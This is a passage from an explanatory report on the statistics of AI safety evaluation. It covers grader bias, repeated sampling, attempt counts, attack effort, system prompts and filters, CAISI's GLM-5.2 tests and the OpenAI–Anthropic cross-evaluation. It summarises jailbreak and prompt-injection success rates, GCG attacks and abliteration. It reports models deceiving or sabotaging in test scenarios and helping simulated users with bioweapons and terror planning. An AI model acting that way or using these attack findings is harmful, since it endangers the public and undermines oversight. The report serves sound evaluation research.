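The gap between the graders also depended on which model they were grading. GPT-5.4-nano graded more answers as unsafe than Sonnet did, by 54 percentage points for Gemini but less than 5 points for Grok. Averaged over both sets of instructions, GPT-5.4-nano graded about 66% of Gemini's answers and about 9% of Grok's as unsafe. If the same gaps apply to these answers (Afrasyab calculated them on a somewhat larger set), Sonnet would grade about 12% and 4% as unsafe, and the difference between the models would shrink from 57 points to about 8.

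Afrasyab concludes that GPT-5.4-nano's verdicts are reliable for direction and ranking, but not for absolute rates. That seems a little generous, because in an additional test with contradictory medical evidence, GPT-5.4-nano graded Gemini as worse under the new instructions while Sonnet graded it as better.

### Graders from the same developer

People often suspect that an AI grader favours models from its own developer. This is hard to test because a grader may prefer its own answers simply for being better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that naive comparisons can fail to separate favouritism from a real difference in quality.

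*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different graders ranked the same medical answer. Every grader ranked its own answer higher than the outside graders did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the graders were mostly responding to something in the text itself. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found that every grader it tested favoured its own output, and that models in the Qwen family tended to favour one another.

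These two studies are about the quality of answers, and the evidence about safety verdicts is more mixed. In the study of keyword rules and refusals, two small open models, SmolLM2 and GLM-4, counted nearly all of their own family's answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not count as refusals. But *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong tendency for graders to report lower failure rates for models from their own family.

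*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health counselling, found no such tendency either, but it did find that two graders, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, often disagreed about whether the same answer was harmful. They agreed on 60% of the answers from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5, which is little better than a coin toss. For five of the eight models, their agreement was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and for Llama 3.1 it was only 41%. When two graders give opposite verdicts on one answer, one of them must be wrong whatever the model did, although *MHSafeEval* attributes the disagreement to real differences in how the models behave. A grader from an uninvolved developer removes one source of suspicion, but it does not make the errors equal across models.

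### The same grader, run twice

An AI grader can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this with aisev, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set its grader's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on the least stable borderline items split about evenly between pass and fail.

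Setting the temperature to 0 helped but did not solve the problem. In Tamba's 690 calls to models from two providers, the grades for one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when the grader had to pick the most likely next piece of text at every step. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting, so testers who use them as graders cannot apply even this partial fix.

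*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) classes an unset temperature as a coding fault because defaults differ between providers and can change over time. If a grading tool leaves the temperature unset, two teams could run it a few months apart and get different verdicts without changing anything.

How much this matters depends on the test. Tamba chose borderline items, and most answers are presumably easier to grade. At temperature 0, eight of the 11 graders that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied barely changed between runs, while the other three changed by 3% to 6%. Averaging repeated scores also helps. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had an AI grader score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the answers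 equally well at both temperatures.

Random changes in a grader's verdict on the same answer are most serious when a test has few items or when a single verdict decides whether a model passes. They largely average out over thousands of answers, but a grader's consistent bias against one model does not. Tamba recommends publishing how often a grader's verdicts change alongside the scores, which requires grading at least some answers more than once.

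### Checking a grader against people

Testers have to measure a grader's errors on each model separately to find out whether they differ between models. People label a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the grader decided. Comparing their labels with the grader's decisions gives a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR) for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting grader performance this way and note that jailbreaking studies rarely do.

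A grader's TPR is hard to estimate when the model being tested is very safe. If a model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time, a random sample of 200 answers contains about two unsafe ones, which is far too few. Afrasyab's first samples had this problem, so the study added 72 answers chosen to include more unsafe ones. It selected questions with missing information and instructions that pushed the model to commit to an answer, without using the graders' verdicts. Choosing answers that a grader had flagged would have inflated its TPR by leaving out the unsafe answers it missed. Even then, the physicians judged only six of the 66 usable answers unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six, but the 95% confidence interval for its TPR still ran from 61% to 100%.

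This uncertainty has to carry over into the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for its variance. In the terms used here, it is

[O(1 − O)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)².

Here *O* is the observed rate over *n* answers, α is the corrected rate, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers that people labelled. The first term is the sampling error of the test. The other two come from not knowing the FPR and TPR exactly, and running more prompts does not reduce them.

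Suppose the two models in the earlier example, with true rates of 1% and 12%, each give 1,000 answers, and people label 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers from each. The 95% margin of error is then about 4 percentage points for both corrected rates. The safer model's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, so the data would fit a true risk ratio of 3 about as well as one of 50.

Nearly all of the safer model's uncertainty comes from the FPR, because a rate of 3% among 100 safe answers is based on about three false alarms. Labelling 2,000 safe answers instead of 100 would cut the margin to about 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, about ten answers of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the rest of the labelling. In one of their examples, with a less accurate grader, getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 labels, no matter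 how many answers the grader has checked.

### One set of error rates for every model

Pan and colleagues' system for detecting medical falsehoods caught 83% of the bad answers in a labelled set of 260 and wrongly flagged about 20% of the good ones. They used a simulation to account for uncertainty in the system's error rates and in the observed rate. They drew plausible values for these rates 10,000 times, applied the Rogan-Gladen correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

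The reported average rates of falsehood are 62.6% for nine proprietary models and 72.5% for six open ones, which works out to about 67% across all fifteen. Correcting 67% gives about 74%, which matches the reported overall average, so the two group figures are probably uncorrected.

The weakness is that Pan and colleagues used the same error rates for all 15 models. Suppose that proprietary and open models both really gave false answers 74% of the time, but the system caught 78% of the falsehoods from proprietary models and 91% of those from open ones. The observed rates would then almost exactly match those in the study. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a single labelled set cannot rule it out, and the 10,000 simulations do not include this possibility.

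Differences this large do occur. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the true positive rate minus the false positive rate for two AI graders that checked exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A perfect grader scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 and 0.53, so it was much worse at grading answers from a model in its own family. The differences were smaller in mathematics.

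When Fiedler used shared error rates to correct the comparison in the more difficult subject, the correction identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. This happened partly because the correction divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so a value of 0.3 more than triples any error in the false positive rate. Fiedler recommends reporting this value for each model, with a confidence interval, and not sharing error rates between models if their values clearly differ. A confidence interval that includes zero for the difference between models doesn't justify sharing, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

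Prediction-powered inference is a simpler correction that does not need the TPR or FPR. Suppose a grader flags 13.4% of a model's answers. In a random sample of 200 answers, it flags 27, while people find 24 to be unsafe. The grader has overcounted by 3 in 200, or 1.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 11.9%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

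Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because it works even if the labelled sample and the test contain different shares of unsafe answers, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. That condition is doubtful when comparing models, and checking it requires labels from every model anyway. Testers who have a random labelled sample from each model are probably better off with prediction-powered inference. Rogan-Gladen remains useful when unsafe answers are so rare that testers have to seek them out.

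### When the correction fails

The Rogan-Gladen correction can give impossible results. In Afrasyab's set of 66 usable answers, GPT-5.4-nano had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 45%. With these rates, the correction turns the 49.3% flagged in the main test under ordinary instructions into about 8%, and the 24.7% flagged under the new instructions into −37%. A grader with an FPR of 45% would flag about 45% of the answers even if all were safe. Since it flagged only 24.7%, its FPR on those answers must have been much lower than in the labelled set, which deliberately included difficult cases.

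Some researchers set results below zero to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. This gives a possible value, but it can hide a sign that the error rates came from the wrong sample.

If a grader flags nothing, its results can't be corrected, because the correction formula always gives zero or less when the observed rate is zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI grader checked the work of agents that handle customer transactions and found no defects in one batch, although people confirmed 23.

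Any faults in the human labels also carry over into the correction. If Afrasyab had kept the discarded verdicts, GPT-5.4-nano's false alarms would have looked like correct detections.

When a grader is this unreliable, testers can leave it out and use the human labels alone. If people label a random sample of 300 answers and find 12% unsafe, the margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points. That is too wide to separate two very safe models, but 50 labelled answers per model would be plenty to detect a gap as large as CAISI's 94% against 8%.

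## Sampling settings, number of attempts and attack effort

Even with a perfect grader, a violation rate depends on how the testers sampled the answers. A model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so a tester who asks ten times will find more failures than one who asks once. A tester who also tries many kinds of attack will find still more.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

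A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model uses those probabilities to draw one at random. The first few draws matter a great deal for safety, because an answer usually refuses if it opens with "I can't" and complies if it opens with "Sure".

To make the draws more or less random, the software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose at temperature 1 an opening that begins a refusal has a probability of 90%, and one that begins a compliant answer has a probability of 10%. The compliant opening drops to about 1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 25% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. The random seed is the number that starts the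 sequence of draws, so in principle a run with the same seed and settings gives the same answer.

Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. The computers that serve a model process many requests together, and the mix of requests affects how they round numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen and everything after it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of answers at temperature 0 were identical when the testers repeated a run. The verdicts changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes nearly cancelled out. Even so, the difference in harm rates that the study measured moved by 1 to 6 percentage points between runs, so a gap of a few points between two models could come from this variation alone.

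Many recent models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before they answer. More reasoning does not always make a model safer. In hijacking tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 without reasoning followed the planted instructions in 17.4% of attempts in coding tasks and 17.8% in web browsing. With reasoning on, the coding rate fell to 7.0% but the browsing rate rose to 31.5%. The newer Opus 5's rates changed much less. In coding, Opus 4.8's rate was about 43 times Opus 5's without reasoning and 13 times with it. In browsing, it was about 4 times as high without reasoning and 9 times as high with it.

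A published refusal rate may not show whether the model was tested with reasoning. In a September 2026 test of malicious computer tasks, Anthropic averaged results with and without reasoning for its Opus and Sonnet models, but used only results with reasoning for its Mythos models. Opus 5 refused 94% of the tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 86%, and some of that gap could come from the different settings.

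Giving every model the same temperature may not make a comparison fair, because the same value can produce different amounts of randomness in different models, and some models no longer accept the setting. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model at its developer's recommended temperature with maximum reasoning. Using the recommended temperature is closer to how people are likely to use a model, but it lets each developer choose one of the test conditions.

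### How often verdicts change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's responses to the same prompt differ in safety. Four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. An AI grader classed every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 answers were not all classed the same.

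That range overstates how often a model switches between safe and unsafe, because it also counts changes from refusing to giving limited help with warnings. The share depends on the grader too, and for Llama it was 32% with one and 27% with another. Testing more settings can only increase the share. With five runs at a single temperature, the share was 9.5% at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1.

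A more stable model is also not necessarily safer. Gemma's verdict changed least often, but it had the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%. Qwen 3 refused 92.5% of the time, yet its verdict changed on more prompts than any other model's. Many of the least stable prompts asked for song lyrics or passages from books, where the right answer is less obvious than for a request about bombs.

Larsen tested only open models of up to 12 billion parameters, without jailbreaks, so the 18% to 28% range is weak evidence about frontier models. There is less evidence on those. *RefusalBench* (2026) asked frontier models each of its biology questions five times at temperature 0.7, and warns that five trials are too few to describe rare behaviour. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 10% of the time, five trials have a 59% chance of producing no unsafe answers. Ten trials, the number Anthropic uses for each malicious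 coding prompt, have a 35% chance.

Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority verdict across all 20 answers on only 92.4% of prompts, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. Repeated answers matter more for judging individual prompts than for estimating a model's overall violation rate. One answer to each of several hundred prompts gives the right rate on average, because chance errors in either direction balance out.

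In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) argues that testing with few samples systematically underestimates risk. Broadwater compared GPT-4o and three open models on about 225 prompts, first with three answers per prompt and then with 20 to 100. Some models with similar benchmark scores differed up to twofold in how often they failed. But the benchmark score gave half marks for some answers, while the failure rate counted failures, so the different measures may explain part of the gap. More samples make an estimate of the failure rate per attempt more precise but do not push it upwards. They do raise the share of prompts that have failed at least once.

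### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that a model fails on a prompt with probability *p* at each attempt, regardless of what happened before. It withstands one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *K* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

For a model that fails 1% of the time and another that fails 12% of the time, the formula gives:

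| Attempts | Safer model | Weaker model | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 12% | 12 | 11 points |
| 10 | 9.6% | 72.1% | 7.5 | 63 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | nearly 100% | 1.6 | 37 points |

The ratio shrinks because the weaker model's rate approaches 100% while the safer model's rate keeps rising. The safer model's developer could make it look good by reporting the ratio for one attempt, and a rival could report the equally accurate ratio for a hundred.

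Grading errors also build up over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and its errors are independent, a model that gives only safe answers has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 attempts. Testers who allow many attempts therefore need a grader with very few false alarms, or people to check the answers it flags.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone who wants instructions for a crime can keep asking a chatbot and needs to succeed only once. An attacker who plants an instruction in an email may get only one attempt at each victim, but as Anthropic points out, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. The success rate for a single attempt then determines how many victims to expect.

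*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance and publish results for a series of attempt numbers, so that nobody can pick a favourable one afterwards. It also recommends stating what happens after an early success and how much the attempts differed. Few developers publish results for a series of attempt numbers. When VentureBeat compared what 2026 safety documents reported about planted instructions, it found results for several numbers of attempts from Anthropic but not from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

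### How failures are spread over prompts

The formula gives the chance of failure on one prompt. A model's average failure rate is not enough to apply the formula to a whole prompt set, because two models with the same average can behave very differently over repeated attempts. Suppose that both fail 10% of the time. If the first has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at every prompt, it will fail at least once on about 65% of the prompts after ten attempts at each (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the second always fails on one prompt in ten and never on the others, it will fail on only 10% of the prompts, however many attempts are made.

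Real models fall between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its average is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). For a large number of attempts, the share of prompts that have not yet failed is approximately

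*C* ÷ *K*ᵃ,

where *C* is a constant that depends on *a* and *b*. A small *a* means that many prompts almost never fail, so extra attempts achieve little. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are right.) The table shows four spreads with the same 10% average, using the exact version of the formula for the two in the middle.

| Spread of failure rates | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
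|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 10% of the time | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| Moderately uneven (*a* = 1, *b* = 9) | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| Very uneven (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.9) | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| One prompt in ten always fails | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Published results suggest that attacks vary a good deal in how likely they are to succeed. In CAISI's early hijacking tests, the success rate rose from 57% to 80% with 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, two attempts would have been enough. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attack had a 4.7% chance on each attempt, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

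When failures are spread unevenly across prompts, the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On one attempt, a model that fails 5% of the time on every prompt fails half as often as a model that always fails on one prompt in ten. After ten attempts, testers will have broken 40% of the first model's prompts and 10% of the second's. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between two attack methods used on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that did worse on one attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other.

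Running 1,000 attempts on every prompt is expensive, so Feng and colleagues tried to predict the result from 100. They estimated *a* from the number of successes on each of 159 harmful requests. They then multiplied the share of requests on which all 100 attempts failed by (100 ÷ 1,000)ᵃ to estimate the share on which all 1,000 would fail. Over 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, the predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12 points, because the formula predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. The study covered only two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and testers have to estimate *a* again for each new model, attack, grader or prompt set.

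### When one side gets more attempts

In the comparison by Huang and colleagues described earlier, one method had 392 attempts, from eight answers at each of 49 sampling settings, while the established method had only one. The established method had produced 500 versions of each prompt and used the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest it would have been fairer to test 392 of those versions and count a success if any of them worked.

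Huang and colleagues concluded that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 prompts to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and collected 49 answers at each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 attempts. Most of the apparent vulnerability therefore came from combining more random sampling with many attempts.

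Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat each of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts 50 times, at a high temperature and without a jailbreak. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different graders and many of the prompts are harmless, so 83% is a poor measure of danger. But the result shows that a jailbreak's success rate over 50 attempts needs to be compared with 50 attempts without the jailbreak, rather than just one.

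The same data can also produce very different ratios depending on what testers count. In its coding test, Anthropic allowed 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. With reasoning on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, a ratio of about 12.5. At least one attempt succeeded in 23 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 13 for Opus 5, a ratio of 1.8. The first ratio is the better comparison for an attacker who makes one attempt on each of many targets, and the second for an attacker who can make 200 attempts on one target.

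### Equal effort from the attackers

Testers also have to decide how hard to attack each model, and "the same effort" can mean several things. The simplest rule is to use the same attacks on every model, as Anthropic did with a fixed set from a public competition. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 20.0% and 2.0%, so the ratio between them fell from about 16 to 10 while the difference grew from about 3 percentage points to 18.

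This rule measures how well each model resists a known collection of attacks, for example when criminals reuse old ones without adapting them. It takes few resources and is easy to repeat. But the result depends on where the attacks came from, and Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest because that model took part in the competition that supplied them. The coding test may have a similar problem, because an automated attacker practised on the test scenarios with older models before it was used on the new ones. If Opus 4.8 was one of those older models, the attacks suited it better than Opus 5, and some of Opus 5's measured improvement is an artefact of the test.

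A competition between human attackers doesn't ensure equal effort either. Gray Swan, a security company, reports that 464 people made over 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models in three weeks, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt and include every failed experiment, so they also depend on the skill and persistence of the people who chose to attack each model. Differences in effort are unlikely to explain the whole 17-fold gap, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

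A more demanding rule is to choose the strongest attack for each model. CAISI's hijacking test of GLM-5.2 used 31 publicly available attacks, four malicious tasks and three places to hide an instruction (emails, calendar events and documents). For every combination of model, task and hiding place, CAISI found the attack that succeeded most often on a development set of scenarios, then measured its success on a separate test set. Different models could therefore face different attacks. The results estimate how often an attacker would succeed after trying all 31 attacks on the same model beforehand.

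Without the separate test set, the measured success rate would be too high because of regression to the mean. Suppose that 30 attacks all have a true success rate of 10%, and testers try each on 30 prompts. On average, the best-looking attack will succeed on nearly seven prompts by luck alone, or about 22%, more than double its true rate. CAISI also chose the best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model in a test with 30 malicious cyber requests, but its description of that test mentions no separate set, so those rates may be somewhat too high.

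A model's resistance to the strongest public attack is weak evidence of how it would fare against attackers who write their own. None of the 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, and recorded the best success rate so far after each new candidate. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it was narrower than the test with public attacks, but it is more informative about a determined attacker.

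Recording success against the number of candidates leads to a third rule, which is to let attackers continue until they succeed and compare the attempts, hours or money needed to break each model. The research organisation FAR.AI publishes a leaderboard based on cost. For the two models with failure rates of 1% and 12%, the average number of attempts before the first success is 100 and about 8. The ratio between these averages stays at about 12 however many attempts the testers allow, whereas the ratio of success rates shrinks as they allow more.

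Feng and colleagues inverted their formula to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of the requests. For three combinations of attack, model and grader, the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223, and the estimates based on 200 attempts per request were within 20% of them.

The measured effort needed to break a model depends on the attacker used, and a better automated attacker could reduce that effort by different amounts for each model. The number of attempts also leaves out the risk of getting caught. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely know the exact system they are attacking and become easier to detect as they repeat their attempts. Some attacks never succeed within the budget, so the average effort is unknown. Leaving those runs out would make the safest models look easier to break than they are. If more than half of the runs succeed, testers can report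 the median effort instead. Otherwise, they can report that the median is above the budget.

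## System prompts, safeguards and how the model is reached

Two teams can test the same model with the same prompts, grader and number of attempts and still test different things, because a model's name may refer to a file of weights, an interface that developers pay to use, or an app. The violation rate can differ among the three.

### What a model's name refers to

Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them decides everything else about the setup. A customer who uses an API (a developer interface) sends requests to a model on a company's servers. The customer usually writes the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message), but the company controls the hardware and any filters. In a consumer app such as ChatGPT, the company also writes the system prompt and chooses the tools.

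| | Downloaded weights | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tester's choice | Mostly the customer's choice | Company's choice |
| Filters | None unless the tester adds them | Depends on the company and sometimes the customer | Usually on |
| Tools, such as web search | Whatever the tester builds | Customer's choice | Company's choice |
| Numerical precision of the weights | Tester's choice | Company's choice | Company's choice |

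Refusals that a developer trains into the weights are model-level safeguards, and they are present in all three columns. Filters and classifiers that run around the model are system-level safeguards. A test of downloaded weights normally measures only the model-level safeguards, while a test of an app measures both together.

### Small settings on a self-hosted model

Running the weights gives a tester control over the test, but also many chances to get a detail wrong. One such detail is the chat template, the markers that software puts around each message to distinguish the user's words from the system prompt and the model's earlier answers. Another is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Using 8 bits instead of 16, for example, roughly halves the memory the model needs and slightly changes its answers.

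Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured the effect of such details on Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They used GCG, an attack that repeatedly alters a string of characters attached to a harmful request to find a version that makes the model comply. They ran it for 250 rounds on each of 100 requests and counted a request as broken if any attempt worked.

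| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Default template in Hugging Face's software, 16-bit weights | 85% |
| Meta's recommended template, 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message, 16-bit weights | 47% |

The system message made by far the largest difference, and in a direction that few testers would guess, since the attack worked more often with the message than without it. The other differences are weaker evidence. With 100 requests, chance alone could produce a gap of 11 or 12 percentage points between two independent runs. Using the same requests in every run probably narrows that margin, but it still leaves the effects of the template and of quantization uncertain. (Beyer and colleagues also give a drop of 14 points for the 8-bit version, but this compares it with the 85% setup, so the template changed as well.)

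In another experiment, Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on the older Llama 2 7B, which begins every answer with a whitespace token. The attack succeeded on 91% of requests when the program accounted for this token and 63% when it did not. A tester who overlooked the token would think the model safer than it is, and would see no sign of the error in the printed answers.

Both models are small and old, and GCG needs access to the weights, so these numbers probably don't apply to frontier models. But instructions matter for newer models too, as the drop in unsafe answers in Afrasyab's medical study shows.

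A setting that raised every model's rate by the same number of points would not change the risk difference between them. But testing one model cannot show whether a setting affects all models equally, so testers have to vary it on each model they compare.

### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 report on Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 describes its test settings in unusual detail. CAISI reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services and, for the security and safeguard tests, left their system-level safeguards on, as they are for the general public. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, which is how it expected organisations that host the models themselves to run them. It did not use Z.ai's own interface and warned that tests there might give different results, especially for security and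 safeguards.

CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for the system prompt and sampling settings. It ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. To check for mistakes in the setup, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one on science questions and one on mathematics. This check is sensible but better at catching faults that harm capability than faults that affect refusals. For example, a missing system message might hardly change a mathematics score but still change how often the model complies with harmful requests.

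GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with the most effective public jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine but weren't worded in an openly malicious way, and it refused none of them.

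The comparison with the US models is useful for a company choosing between using GPT-5.5 as OpenAI serves it and running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, because only the first option would come with filters. But the comparison doesn't show which developer is better at training a model to refuse, because the US results combine training with filters. The comparison among the Chinese models is better evidence about training, since CAISI ran them all without added filters.

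CAISI could have separated the two effects for some US models. It ran its capability tests on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off, to measure the most the models could do. Asking those versions the biology questions would have shown how much of the difference from GLM-5.2 came from the filters.

A filter's effect depends on what the model already refuses, so a reader can't assume that it stops a fixed share of harmful answers. Suppose that 80 of 100 harmful requests are blatant and 20 are disguised, and that a filter blocks all the blatant ones and none of the disguised ones. Model A refuses every blatant request and answers ten disguised ones. Model B answers 40 blatant requests and ten disguised ones. Without the filter, A's violation rate is 10% and B's is 50%. The filter stops four-fifths of B's harmful answers and none of A's, so both rates are 10% when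 it is on.

CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 do not include any filters Z.ai may run on its own service, so users of that service may be better protected than the figures suggest. But the figures may understate the risk from anyone who has the weights, who could edit them to remove the model's refusals, a technique called abliteration. CAISI did not test edited models, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only what an attacker can do by prompting.

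Readers of capability scores also need to know whether the public can use the version tested. On ExploitBench, the full set of browser-engine tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scores come from versions with the filters off, which the public can't use, while anyone can download GLM-5.2. If the filters stop most of this work in the public versions, GLM-5.2 may be the most useful of the three to a criminal despite having the lowest score.

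### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested those four OpenAI models alongside its own. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models to keep them from interrupting the tests, which made the exercise closer to a comparison of the models themselves.

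OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following a system prompt when a user tried to talk them out of it, slightly ahead of o3. Its own o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better. But after reading many of the answers in one jailbreak test, OpenAI attributed most of the gap to mistakes by its AI grader. The grader often misjudged answers that redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it, and it made these mistakes more often with Claude. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios, 100 times each, that tempted models to deceive or sabotage. Sonnet 4 and o3 did so least often, and the two companies' models showed almost no difference overall.

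In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report. But OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks.

OpenAI warned that it did not aim for an exact comparison, because the companies had different access to the models and each knew its own models much better. Both companies' tests could have favoured one side. OpenAI had collected the prompts for its system-prompt test by attacking its own models, and had developed almost all the deception scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. This probably put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, as with other prompts chosen because they broke a particular model. Claude's narrow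 lead over o3 in the system-prompt test is therefore weak evidence that Claude is better.

Anthropic's tests probably put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage too. Claude models did much of the scoring. Most tests also ran through text-based tools that did not follow OpenAI's advice on using its interface, which may have held back the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Some tests relied on prefilling (writing the first words of a model's answer for it), which OpenAI's interface doesn't offer to outside users. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported.

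o3 outperformed Opus 4 despite these handicaps, so that result is fairly convincing. The poor result for o4-mini is harder to interpret because the tools may have contributed to it. The tools are less likely to explain the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models.

The system prompt matters more for those two. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, under a headline about AI models that helped plan terror attacks, explains that the simulated users worked under a system prompt that encouraged compliance. Customers using the developer interface can write such a prompt, but people using ChatGPT cannot replace OpenAI's. The finding is therefore much better evidence of what a malicious developer might have got from GPT-4o with some filters relaxed than of what an ordinary ChatGPT user would have got.

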